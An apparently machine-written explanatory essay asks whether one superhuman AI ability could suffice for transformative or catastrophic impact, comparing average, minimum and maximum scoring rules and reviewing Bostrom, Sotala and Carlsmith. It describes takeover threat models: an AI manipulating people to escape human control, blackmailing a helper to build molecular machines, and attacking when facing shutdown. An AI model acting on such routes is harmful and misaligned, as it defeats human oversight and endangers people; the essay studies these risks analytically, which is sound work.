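# Is one superhuman AI capability enough for transformative impact?

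## Combining uneven abilities by average, minimum or maximum

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can outperform every living person at one task and fail at others that most people find easy. A chess engine can beat the world champion but cannot read a newspaper. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can do far more than a chess engine, but their pattern of strengths and weaknesses also differs from a person's. Some writers now think one superhuman ability, such as breaking into computer networks or doing AI research, could transform or endanger society even if the same system stays mediocre at most other work. They therefore think it is a mistake to wait for machines to match people across the board, which for decades was the usual question about the future of AI. Critics answer that transforming or endangering society takes many abilities at once, along with people, money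 and equipment.

Much of this disagreement is over facts about particular abilities, but some of it comes from an unstated choice about how to combine uneven scores into a verdict on the whole system. Two people can agree on every score and still disagree about whether the system is "ahead of humans", because one averages the scores and the other looks at the highest.

### Profiles, and what makes one jagged

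A *capability profile* is a system's scores, s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, on n separate abilities. A system is *superhuman* at a task if it does the task, as stated, better than the best human experts under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a program may beat any expert given ten minutes but lose to the same expert given a week.

A profile is *jagged* if its strengths and weaknesses differ sharply from the human pattern. A surgeon who cannot sing has an uneven profile but not a jagged one, because that combination is ordinary in humans. Other human abilities usually occur together. A person who can multiply seven-digit numbers mentally can almost certainly count the chairs in a room, but a pocket calculator can do only the multiplication. Employers and examiners rely on such links when they test a few abilities and infer the rest. That inference is unsafe with a jagged system, because a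 brilliant result or a foolish mistake on one test is only weak evidence of how competent the system is elsewhere.

### Three rules for one list of scores

A *compensatory rule* lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. The simplest example is the mean, (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n. A weighted mean, w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ with weights that sum to 1, also does this, but counts some abilities more than others.

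A *conjunctive rule* sets a threshold cᵢ for each ability and requires every score to meet its threshold (sᵢ ≥ cᵢ for every i). Ogilvie (1978), in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*, gives the example of selecting airline pilots. High intelligence does not make up for poor eyesight, so an applicant below the vision threshold is rejected regardless of other scores.

A *disjunctive rule* requires a score to reach its cutoff on at least one ability (sᵢ ≥ cᵢ for at least one i). American football teams use this rule when they sign a player who kicks superbly and does little else, as does a conservatory that admits a violinist without considering her ability in chemistry.

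When every ability has the same threshold c, the conjunctive rule becomes min(s₁, …, sₙ) ≥ c, because every score reaches c if the lowest one does. The disjunctive rule becomes max(s₁, …, sₙ) ≥ c, because no score reaches c if the highest one doesn't. If the thresholds differ but are all above zero, the same conditions apply to the ratio of each score to its own threshold, with 1 in place of c.

*Probabilistic Subset Conjunction* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2005) defines a rule under which an option is acceptable if it meets at least t of m criteria. Setting t = 1 gives the disjunctive rule, t = m gives the conjunctive rule, and values in between give intermediate rules. A *peak-based rule* judges a system by its strongest ability, and a *breadth-based rule* judges it by how many abilities are strong or by how weak the weakest is. Each increase in t above 1 moves the rule from peak-based towards breadth-based.

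Three invented systems are scored below on three abilities, where 100 is the level of the best human experts in each.

| System | Scores | Average | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 300, 0, 0 | 100 | 300 | 0 |
| Uneven system | 180, 90, 30 | 100 | 180 | 30 |
| Generalist | 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three systems have the same average. Ranked by maximum, the specialist comes first, then the uneven system, then the generalist. Ranking them by minimum reverses the order. All three comparisons are correct. The generalist is not superhuman at anything, although many people would pick it as the most formidable of the three.

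Which systems pass also depends on the threshold. At 100, all three pass the disjunctive rule, but only the generalist passes the conjunctive one. At 150, the generalist no longer passes the disjunctive rule, and at 200 only the specialist does. At 30, both the generalist and the uneven system pass the conjunctive rule. So two disjunctive rules, "at least one ability at expert level" and "at least one ability far beyond expert level", pick out different systems.

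Averages and maxima also depend on the scale, and it is unclear what being three times as good as the best expert would mean. If gains beyond 150 make no practical difference and scores are capped there, the averages become 50, 90 and 100, so the three systems are no longer tied. The specialist and the uneven system now tie on the maximum. The threshold rules with the bar at 100 give the same answers as before, because they depend only on which side of the bar each score falls. An average needs a common numerical scale on which differences are meaningful, and a comparison of maxima needs at least a common ranking across abilities. Separate thresholds need neither, which is a practical advantage when the abilities are as unlike as chemistry and persuasion.

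### Where the rules come from

The conjunctive and disjunctive rules are much older than the argument about AI and come from psychologists who studied how people judge and select other people. Kohli and Jedidi trace both rules to H. M. Johnson in 1935, by way of a 1951 work by Coombs. In a 1964 paper on social selection, Robyn Dawes discussed selecting people on several criteria at once. The disjunctive rule looks most natural in this setting, because a selector who wants one outstanding talent has no reason to average it with the candidate's other qualities.

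Until 1970, the usual assumption was that people judge an option by a weighted sum of its attributes. That year the psychologist Einhorn approximated the two threshold rules with smooth nonlinear functions that could be fitted to data. These functions fitted some decision data better than the weighted sum did.

Ogilvie gives the conjunctive function as a weighted sum of logarithms: log Y = b₁ log X₁ + … + bₙ log Xₙ, where Y is the overall judgement, the X's are the pieces of information and the b's are weights. Without the logarithms, the sum becomes a product, Y = X₁^b₁ × … × Xₙ^bₙ, which falls sharply when any factor is near zero. With equal weights of one third, the specialist gets 0, the uneven system about 79 and the generalist 100. The function is a softened minimum, in which weak scores lower the result more than strong ones raise it. The disjunctive function curves the opposite way,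 nearly flat over low scores and steep near the top, so the best score largely determines the result.

Later results were mixed. Ogilvie describes two studies that Einhorn published in 1971. In one, graduating business and engineering students chose among jobs, and the conjunctive model did better than the linear one. In the other, faculty and graduate students judged applicants for graduate school, and the two models did equally well. Einhorn had expected people to use cut-offs when a wrong acceptance would have serious consequences. Ogilvie tested this by asking people to rate 40 job applicants based on six numerical scores. The linear model generally fitted better, though the conjunctive model fitted equally well in one experiment when the stakes were high. Ogilvie left out the disjunctive model because it had done poorly in several studies.

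These studies measured how people form opinions of applicants, so they are not evidence against judging AI systems by their peak abilities. If people seldom judge an applicant by the single best score, that may be because human abilities tend to occur together, and few applicants have one outstanding score and no other strengths. The studies do suggest that assessors used to judging people will average an AI system's abilities out of habit.

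### The rule depends on the outcome

*Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives* (MacCrimmon, 1968), published by the RAND Corporation, surveyed such methods and applied them all to one problem. It scored three imaginary weapon systems on six attributes, each on a ten-point scale. The weighted averages were 6.5 for system X, 4.6 for Y and 6.7 for Z. Choosing the system with the highest minimum score also gave Z, whose lowest score was 5. Choosing by the highest single score gave a tie between X and Y at 10. Y tied for first because of its delivery time alone, even though its average was the lowest by a wide margin.

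MacCrimmon thought neither the minimum nor the maximum worked well as a general method. Judged by the minimum, a system that is poor on one attribute and outstanding on the rest loses to a system that is middling on all of them. Judged by the maximum, a system with one 10 and otherwise 2s and 3s beats a system with all 9s. But the minimum suits a chain, where all the links bear the load at once, and a contest against an opponent who chooses where to strike. The maximum is reasonable when it does not matter which single purpose the user pursues. That condition applies fairly directly to AI. Someone who wants to do damage and does not care how can pick whichever ability is strongest and ignore the rest, but someone who needs a particular job done cannot.

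An average is a good guide only when each ability is worth roughly the same whatever the others are. With the weights in MacCrimmon's example, a weapon's very high explosive yield with very low accuracy contributes 2.05 points to the total, very low yield with very high accuracy contributes 2.45, and very high levels of both contribute 4.05. The weapon with both therefore scores 98 per cent higher than the inaccurate one and 65 per cent higher than the weak one, but those two weapons may destroy nothing. Yield is worth little without accuracy, and a sum of separately scored attributes ignores that dependence. Economists handle it with production functions, which relate an output to its inputs.

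Kohli and Jedidi's medical example helps explain why averages work so often in practice. They fitted their at-least-t rule to 569 breast tumours, using seven characteristics of the cells, and the best fit required two of the seven for a diagnosis of cancer. An ordinary logistic regression, which is compensatory, fitted the same tumours almost exactly as well. Yet for a tumour with low values on two important characteristics and high values on the other five, the regression gave a probability of cancer below 0.2 per cent, and the threshold rule gave more than one half. No tumour in the data had that profile, because cancerous cells tend to change in several ways at once. When attributes rise and fall together, rival rules can agree on nearly every case, and the data give little reason to prefer one. The rules disagree on jagged systems, so a scoring method's success with people does not show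 that it works for profiles that people do not have.

Judging a system by its best ability, whichever that is, differs from judging it by one particular ability. *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2003) studies a rule of the second kind, take-the-best, which compares two options on the most informative yes-or-no cue and moves to the next cue only if they tie. With three cues there are eight possible profiles and 28 pairs to compare. If the top cue outweighs the other two combined, the rule gets every pair right. If it does not, the rule gets one pair wrong, while counting the cues in each option's favour scores 89 per cent because six pairs end in ties. Hogarth and Karelaia conclude that how well a rule works depends on the environment as much as on the rule. If the specialist's scores in the imaginary example were reordered as (0, 0, 300), its maximum would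 not change, but it would be useless for an outcome that depends on the first ability. Similarly, a claim about AI that rests on skill at computer intrusion concerns one particular column of the table, so a high score in another column does not support it.

### What counts as transformative

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as potential future AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Transformative impact* in the strict sense is change on that scale. Karnofsky's definition depends only on the AI's effect, not on how the system works or how many things it can do.

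Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found that people used the term "transformative AI" too loosely and split it into three levels. All three involve practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources. *Narrowly transformative* AI brings such change mainly to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to warfare. *Transformative* AI brings it to most important aspects of life, as electricity did. *Radically transformative* AI, the only level that matches the strict sense of the term, also shifts the basic measures of human progress and well-being as far as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

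Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone hold that AI could reach any of the levels without fully human-level intelligence, but this only partly supports the claim that one ability is enough. Their examples at the lowest level are narrow: surveillance and swarms of armed drones. Their main route to the top level, however, is a set of systems that together perform most economically relevant work, which requires broad competence across the set. They also mention a route in which AI automates substantial parts of scientific research and so speeds up everything that depends on science. The historical evidence is also ambiguous. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that a single critical technology set off each of the two great revolutions, plant domestication the first and steam power the second, but they find no consensus that any technology alone produced change of that size. Nuclear weapons, their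 model of the narrow case, did not lead to broader change, at least not directly.

A change at any of these levels may be welcome or unwelcome. Impact is *beneficial* when it leaves people better off on the whole, as a cure for a common disease would. It is *disruptive* when it overturns jobs, institutions or the balance of power faster than people can adjust, though it may still be beneficial in the end. It is *catastrophic* when it kills people on a vast scale or does comparable and lasting harm to a civilisation. These kinds of impact can call for different rules for combining abilities, even when the underlying ability is the same. A new drug does good only after other people have tested it, manufactured it and got it to patients, while an attacker may need only one weakness to exploit. So evidence that a single ability is enough for a catastrophe does not show that it is enough for an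 industrial revolution. A catastrophe also need not be transformative in Karnofsky's sense. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people, but the world economy's long-run growth continued much as before.

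## The argument that one superhuman capability is enough

The best-known argument that AI could take over the world is that an AI could become superintelligent, meaning far better than people at nearly everything, and then take control. Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, thinks it is probably a mistake to look only at that case. People worry about superintelligence because they assume it would include whatever abilities a takeover requires. Sotala argues that an AI with only those abilities would still be a cause for concern, even though it would not count as superintelligent.

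A *crucial capability*, in Sotala's terms, is an ability that could cause a catastrophe without superiority in every domain. He concentrates on biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation, and expects that there are others. Other writers make similar claims about benefits. The general argument has four premises:

1. One of a system's abilities can pass the level of the best human experts while its other abilities stay below that level.
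2. Some abilities confer great power or produce great value at that level.
3. Whatever else the effect requires, the system can do without it or get it from elsewhere.
4. Nobody adapts in time to cancel the effect.

If all four hold, a system can have a transformative or catastrophic effect without broad competence.

The same ability has to satisfy both premises, so it isn't enough to support premise 1 with evidence from games and premise 2 with evidence from politics. Chess programs are a good example of premise 1, but playing chess well gives no power over anything else. Political strategy clearly confers power, but the success of chess programs is no evidence that a machine will outdo every statesman while remaining poor at other things.

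One possible case in which all four premises hold is enough to show that breadth is not required, but to conclude that we should expect a system with one great strength to transform society, it must be likely that all four hold. Someone who gives each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the stronger conclusion only about a 24 per cent chance (0.7⁴).

### Why "human-level" is a poor warning line

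Premise 1 requires the gap between abilities to last long enough to matter. If the weak abilities caught up within weeks, what a lopsided system could do would have little practical importance. Whether strengths arrive alone is an empirical question, but the premise already counts against the common habit of treating "human-level AI" as the point at which serious effects begin.

Some writers on AI risk argue that human level is only a proxy for the thresholds people care about, such as the ability to speed up research or to threaten a takeover. When abilities improve at different rates, a system that has just reached human level on the last skill needed for a task will probably be well above it on several of the other skills needed, and still below it on many that the task doesn't involve. Anyone waiting for AI to match people at everything would therefore notice too late that it had crossed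 one of these thresholds. A system's failure at a task is reassuring only if the feared outcome depends on that task.

People can also easily misjudge which abilities an outcome depends on. The first chess programs to beat the best grandmasters very likely had poorer intuition about positions than their opponents, but they made up for this by searching so many moves ahead. An observer who had studied only human players might have concluded that a machine would need good intuition to win.

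### Abilities that confer power

In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six abilities he called cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, explains how an AI seeking control of the world could use each one.

| Superpower | Use to an AI seeking control |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
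| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, gaining support and steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on taking over |

Bostrom's standard for a superpower is higher than outperforming the best human experts. Strategizing, social manipulation and hacking count as superpowers only if the AI is highly skilled compared with its rivals, its targets or security specialists, respectively. For the other three superpowers, the AI has to substantially exceed the combined abilities of the rest of the world. An AI that invented more than any single laboratory, but less than all laboratories together, would be superhuman at research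 but would not have the technology research superpower.

So Bostrom's list supports premise 2 for very high levels of ability but offers little support for premise 1. He thought building a machine with any one of the six abilities was probably as hard as building human-level AI in general. He also left open whether a system could have some of them for long without acquiring the rest, since skill at improving intelligence, for example, might produce the others.

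Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets a weaker condition. A system has "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that, done at an advanced level, grant significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and strategy in business, military or political settings. The system may consist of many smaller systems working together, but it should be able to automate the tasks almost fully. He does not think the condition requires human-level AI or superintelligence.

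This definition supports the claim that a system can be worth worrying about without being good at everything, but it leaves open whether one superhuman ability is enough. "Some set of tasks" may mean several tasks. Carlsmith also deliberately set the threshold low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening even in large numbers. He describes it as closer to a necessary condition for danger than a sufficient one, and he doubts that any good capability threshold is both.

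Carlsmith also points out that how much power a task gives can change dramatically as society and technology change. Being able to break into computers gave people little power in 1950, when there were hardly any computers. So whether premise 2 holds for an ability always depends on the world it is used in, and a list of dangerous abilities can go out of date even if the abilities stay the same.

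*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who denies that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had argued that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their spectacular power over the physical world. Davis answered that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect. Davis was writing about general intelligence, but his point applies at least as well to a single ability. A system can score far above the best expert without being able to bring about much more than before. A small improvement can also have a large effect, if it is just enough to get past a defence that had always held.

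### How strong the ability has to be

How strong a capability must be depends partly on the outcome being considered. Bostrom was concerned with a decisive strategic advantage, which would let an AI achieve complete world domination. Sotala adds a lower level, a *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He defines a catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and cause at least ten million deaths, or roughly one person in 800 today.

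In *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, the Polish translation of the book chapter that sets out his full argument, Sotala (2024) explains why the lower level is needed. If an AI destroyed human civilisation and was itself destroyed in the attack, it would never have dominated the world, yet everyone would call the result a catastrophe. A single ability can reach the lower level much more easily, but the conclusion is weaker, because an ability that could kill ten million people might not be enough to disempower everyone.

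Sotala concedes that even the lower threshold is not fixed, because how good an AI would have to be at biological warfare to pose a major risk depends on how good the world is at defending against it. The same level of capability could be catastrophic in a country with no disease surveillance but manageable in one that detects outbreaks early and produces vaccines quickly. Testing the AI alone therefore cannot settle whether premise 2 holds.

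If the AI itself decides whether to attack, its goals matter as well. Sotala uses a simple model from Carl Shulman, in which P is the chance that an attack succeeds and U is how much the AI values an outcome. A rational AI attacks when

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation).

If success is worth more than failure, this gives a minimum chance of success:

P > [U(cooperation) − U(failure)] / [U(success) − U(failure)].

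Suppose that success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and continued cooperation 60. The AI attacks only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If people are about to shut it down, cooperation might be worth only 10, and it would attack if its chance were above 10 per cent. A system with a modest ability could then attack even though it would probably fail, and even a failed attack might kill many people. The model applies only to an AI that plans and has goals of its own, not to a tool that a person uses to do harm.

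Sotala also thinks catastrophic damage probably does not require superhuman ability. The American and Russian nuclear arsenals could probably already kill most of humanity, and anyone with the authority to use either one could start a world war. The Soviet Union could make about 90 to 100 tonnes of modified smallpox virus a year. He thinks the values of the people in key positions have kept such weapons from causing a catastrophe.

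This shows that a catastrophe doesn't require broad superhuman competence, since people could cause one with no superhuman competence at all. But it also weakens the argument, because it suggests that lack of ability has not been the main obstacle. To show that a superhuman ability would make the difference, the argument needs a case in which people who would do the harm currently can't, and the AI's skill would enable them to.

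### Getting the rest from elsewhere

Almost no ability has a large effect by itself. An ability's *background conditions* are the people, tools, access, resources and weak defences it needs to have that effect. A *sufficient bundle* is a set of abilities that together produce an outcome, given those conditions. The argument is that some sufficient bundle contains only one ability. This is possible because, under Premise 3, everything else is either a background condition or not required.

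Bostrom retells a scenario by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that illustrates the premise. An AI becomes good enough at protein folding to design proteins that do particular jobs. It orders DNA from commercial laboratories and finds someone it can pay, blackmail or deceive into mixing what arrives. The resulting proteins form a primitive molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones. Bostrom comments that only the scientific steps require superhuman skill. Fooling one gullible person takes ordinary skill, and so does the planning, since a human thought of the whole plan.

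The scenario depends on a technology that nobody has built. Even if that technology is possible, the AI would also need ordinary human skill at planning, placing orders and persuading someone. An AI that could only design proteins would need a human partner for the rest. The scenario therefore supports the weaker claim that one superhuman ability can be enough when accompanied by several ordinary ones, not that it can be enough on its own.

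A human partner could supply much of what an AI with one strong ability lacks. In one of Sotala's scenarios, a strategic advisor AI gives Google such good advice that the company becomes too powerful for society to stop. Officially the AI only advises, while Google provides the money, the staff and the legal right to act. But the AI also writes obscure code that finds and sabotages rival AI projects, so it needs a second strong ability, programming, even with a large company behind it.

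Whether people can supply the missing abilities also depends on the kind of disaster. Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that seek power against human wishes, so besides advanced capability he requires that the system make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and that it understand what gaining or losing power would lead to. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, meets the planning condition, but it models only the Go board. A system without these two properties would not try to disempower humanity on its own. A person who wanted power could still do the planning, steer the system through the steps that need judgement, and hide what it was doing. So the same abilities may be enough for deliberate misuse but not for a system to seize power for itself.

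Bostrom questions how much outside helpers could supply. An AI engineer might have to interpret vague requests, foresee how a design will behave in real use, deal with unexpected faults and obtain materials. A helper could buy the materials, but it is harder to see how one could judge a design's behaviour in real use without doing much of the engineering. If helpers can't supply that judgement, the superhuman engineer would need many of the abilities that, according to premise 3, it can do without.

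Sotala adds that an AI might need extra abilities to survive its own attack. If it depended on the human economy for electricity and spare parts, wrecking that economy would harm it too, unless it could rebuild what it needed. This matters to an AI with long-term goals, but it would matter less to one about to be shut down, and not at all to a terrorist who uses an AI and does not mind dying.

### Whether anyone adapts in time

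Premise 4 is about how everyone else responds. People can restrict who uses a dangerous ability, defend against it, or repair the damage afterwards. If an AI can break into computer networks, for example, they could keep it away from criminals, fix the flaws it would exploit, and restore affected services from backups. The premise is true only if all these responses together fail to prevent the effect, so one well-developed defence can be enough to make it false.

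Readers discussing Bostrom's chapter under *Superintelligence 8* argued over an AI that could only trade shares. One feared that it might collect trillions and give its owners dangerous power, including the money to develop a more general AI. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets before it let one actor become so dominant, and would make people sign paper contracts in person if necessary. A further comment was that the AI could still badly disrupt the economy if it gained a large share of the world's assets.

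The reply is plausible for large fortunes because they depend on other people continuing to recognize them. Courts can freeze accounts and exchanges can cancel trades, but no one can undo the deaths from a released pathogen. Other things equal, premise 4 is easier to defend for abilities that do quick and irreversible harm than for those whose power depends on the victims' continued cooperation. Speed matters because an advantage that grows over ten years leaves time for new laws and rival systems, while an attack that takes a weekend may be over before anyone has identified the cause.

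An argument for beneficial effects needs a different fourth premise, that people adapt quickly enough to use what the system produces and nobody blocks it. A benefit such as a new drug reaches patients only through other people's work, so slow adaptation makes it less likely, whereas slow adaptation makes a catastrophe more likely.

### The objection that intelligence has many dimensions

Sotala argues that an AI does not have to be superintelligent in every dimension, only in "the ones we care about". This is a reply to critics of the idea of superintelligence, who often say that intelligence is not one quantity. Because a system can be ahead in memory and behind in common sense, they see no single scale on which a machine could overtake humanity, and no reason to worry that one will.

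Carlsmith replies differently to the same kind of objection. How good a house is to live in also depends on many qualities, but a mansion can still be preferable to a shack. That comparison is easy because the mansion is better in nearly every respect, so it does not help with a jagged system, which Sotala's reply does cover.

Sotala's reply weakens the critics' reassurance, because if catastrophe requires only excellence at spreading disease, it doesn't matter whether intelligence is one quantity or many. However, he writes "ones" in the plural, and elsewhere in the essay he says that many different combinations of capabilities could be as dangerous as superintelligence. His reply therefore shows that an AI does not need every ability to cause a catastrophe, but not that a single ability is enough.

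The reply also makes the argument harder to establish. Someone who argues from superintelligence can leave the details open, because an AI vastly better than people at everything would presumably find some way to win, just as a beginner can expect to lose to a grandmaster without knowing how. Sotala acknowledges that this simplification is unavailable for crucial capabilities. Someone who argues from a crucial capability has to name the ability, say how strong it must be, and explain how it leads to the outcome in a world with particular defences, although these claims have the advantage that people can test them.

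### Specialisation and beneficial effects

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), co-authored by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, argues that an AI does not need to be general to be extremely useful. According to the paper, humans are very useful even though they aren't general either. They are good at the tasks that mattered to their survival and poor at many others, including chess, at which an ordinary computer beats the world's best player.

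They also argue that specialists will usually beat generalists. When computing power is limited, a system that takes on more tasks has less for each, and learning one task can interfere with learning another. Their main example is AlphaFold, which made large gains in predicting the shapes of proteins through training and design choices aimed at that one problem. They do not expect a system that must also fold laundry to match it, unless that system contains something like a protein specialist. They accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, so the case for specialisation depends on how related the tasks are.

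This gives some support to premises 1 and 2. If concentrating on one task is worthwhile, developers have a reason to build systems with one outstanding ability, and AlphaFold shows that such a system can be valuable. The comparison with humans gives much less support. A person who is "specialised" in this sense can still talk, plan, walk, judge character and learn a trade. Human usefulness therefore shows that a mind can be valuable without being able to do everything, but not that one ability is enough. The AI company heads Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk reject even the claim that humans are specialised. Hassabis holds that human brains are extremely general because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. If Hassabis is right, the usefulness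 of humans is evidence that generality is valuable.

The goal they propose, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks beyond human reach. They measure it by how quickly it picks up new skills. This requires a broad ability to learn rather than a single superhuman capability, even if each trained system is narrow. For demanding work such as scientific discovery, they want developers to build the strongest specialists and combine them where needed. Their argument supports many specialised systems over one generalist, but it leaves open whether any one specialist could transform society. Being "extremely useful" is also a much lower standard than having an impact comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

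### Three claims that sound alike

Writers on AI risk often describe it as "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several things could lead to disaster. The word can refer to at least three claims. One is that a single ability is enough for a given outcome. Another is that many separate routes lead to disaster. A third is that, with so many developers, some system will acquire a dangerous ability. Evidence for one of these claims often gives little or no support to the others.

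*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the basic probabilities. If disaster requires several conditions together, it can be no more likely than the least likely of them. If any one of several conditions is enough, disaster is at least as likely as the most likely of them. Suppose there are three independent routes to disaster, each with a 10 per cent chance. The chance that at least one leads to disaster is

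1 − (1 − 0.1)³ = 1 − 0.729 = 0.271,

or about 27 per cent. That is a substantial increase over 10 per cent, but the calculation contains no information about abilities. One route might need only skill at hacking. Another might need five separate things, such as different abilities, access and luck, each with a 63 per cent chance given the ones before. Its total chance is also about 10 per cent (0.63⁵). The answer would be 27 per cent even if all three routes were of the second kind and no single ability were sufficient for anything. Conversely, one ability could be fully sufficient while the total risk was tiny, because no system was likely to acquire it.

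The figure of 27 per cent also depends on the three routes being independent. It would be 10 per cent if they always succeeded or failed together, and 30 per cent if no two could happen together. Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes four routes by which AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity. A software breakthrough could suddenly make use of hardware that is already plentiful, machines could design ever faster machines, they could design ever more intelligent ones, or people could gradually hand over control. He notes that these routes can feed into one another, so they are not independent.

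Sotala concludes that blocking one of these routes is not enough to control AI. That is sound advice if he is right about the routes, but none of them shows that a single ability is enough. The first three start from a *general* AI, which he supposes someone has built. The gradual route can start from simple systems of limited intelligence, which gain power as people upgrade them and hand over more and more of society's work, so it does not rest on one outstanding ability either.

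The Forum entry's example of a conjunctive model is Carlsmith's argument, in which six premises, from the feasibility of powerful planning systems to an existential catastrophe, must all be true. In 2021 he gave about 65 per cent to the first, that it would become possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070, and about 5 per cent to all six together. This implies a probability of about 8 per cent for the other five together if the first is true. He later raised the overall figure to more than 10 per cent. The entry contrasts him with the AI researcher Nate Soares, who treats several conditions as ones that could each cause catastrophe. They disagree about how the steps to disaster combine. Someone could accept Carlsmith's six-part structure and still think that one superhuman ability would satisfy the capability part of the first premise.

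It can be likely that at least one developer will build a system with a particular dangerous ability, even if each developer is unlikely to do so. If 50 developers each had an independent 2 per cent chance, the chance that at least one would build such a system would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. Real developers copy one another's methods and buy similar hardware, so their chances are not independent. Even if we were certain that somebody would build such a system, we still would not know what it could do with the ability.

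Listing the highest AI score in each field can also overstate the danger, because the scores may come from different systems. For example, the best AI for biology, the best for persuasion and the best for hacking may belong to three different companies. If a disaster requires all three abilities, the necessary combination exists only if someone can get access to all three systems and make them work together.

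## What counts as one capability, and whether it arrives alone

Calculators and chess programs already show that one ability can pass expert level while the others stay below it (premise 1). They are easy cases because it is clear what counts as arithmetic or chess and how to score it, which is much less clear for "research". A researcher has to choose a question, design an experiment, get the equipment to work, analyse the results and notice when they look wrong. If a system is excellent at the analysis but very bad with the equipment, whether it is "superhuman at research" depends on what we count as research. "Cyber offence" also covers many skills, from finding a flaw in a program to staying hidden in a network.

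One test of whether several skills form a single capability is whether success at some predicts success at the rest. People who can multiply six-digit numbers can nearly always multiply seven-digit ones, so it would be odd to count these as two capabilities. But a prediction that works for people can fail for machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that image-recognition programs can identify objects reliably in a huge range of conditions and still make mistakes no person would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how language models can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks nearly the same. So even if answering legal questions is one skill for a lawyer, it may be several for a model. Anyone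 who claims that a model is superhuman at it should state the range of questions and how often the model gets them right.

A high test score can also come from a different ability than the one the test is meant to measure. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the term "capability contortions" for workarounds in which a strength makes up for a weakness. For example, a model that cannot reliably recall what it learned in training can search for documents instead. If the test allows searching, the model will seem to have a good memory, but it will do much worse without documents to search.

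### Better than which humans

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way to combine them. Comparing a system with the best experts at one stated task avoids most of this problem, but we still have to decide which tools the experts may use, since a calculator beats an unaided person at arithmetic but only matches a person who has one.

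*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, gives the extreme case of this problem. If people may use any technology they can invent, they can match a superintelligence at any task by building one and having it do the work. To rule this out, the report compares a superintelligence with tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem using the technology of 2010.

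For claims about power, it usually makes more sense to compare a system with people using the tools they would really have. An AI that finds software flaws faster than any unaided expert gives an attacker little advantage over defenders who already run the same AI on their own software.

### More abilities, more peaks

Suppose a system scores 80 in mathematics, the average of its scores in algebra, geometry and statistics. At least one of those three scores must be 80 or more, because an average can't be higher than every number in it. Replacing "mathematics" with the three narrower abilities can therefore raise the system's best score but not lower it, and can lower its worst score but not raise it. This change to the list can make the same system look stronger under a rule based on its best score and weaker under a rule based on its worst.

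A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose people's scores on each ability follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About one person in 740 then scores above 3 on a given ability. Now suppose a system of average human ability has its score on each of n abilities drawn independently from that distribution. Each score has a 0.99865 chance of being below 3, so the chance that at least one is above 3 is 1 − 0.99865ⁿ.

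| Number of abilities | Expected best score | Chance that at least one exceeds 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 74% |

An evaluator who tests this ordinary system on 1,000 abilities will probably find one at which it outperforms all but one person in 740, but will almost certainly not find one by testing only ten.

However, a score of 3 is far below superhuman. About one person in a billion scores above 6, and the chance that any of the 1,000 scores exceeds 6 is about one in a million. A long list of abilities can therefore make an average system look remarkable, but it is very unlikely to make the system look superhuman unless its abilities vary more than this. If their standard deviation is 2, the expected best of 1,000 scores doubles to 6.48, and the chance that at least one exceeds 6 is 74 per cent.

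The model also assumes that abilities are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose that any two abilities have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always rise and fall together. We can then write the score on ability i as

sᵢ = √ρ × G + √(1 − ρ) × eᵢ,

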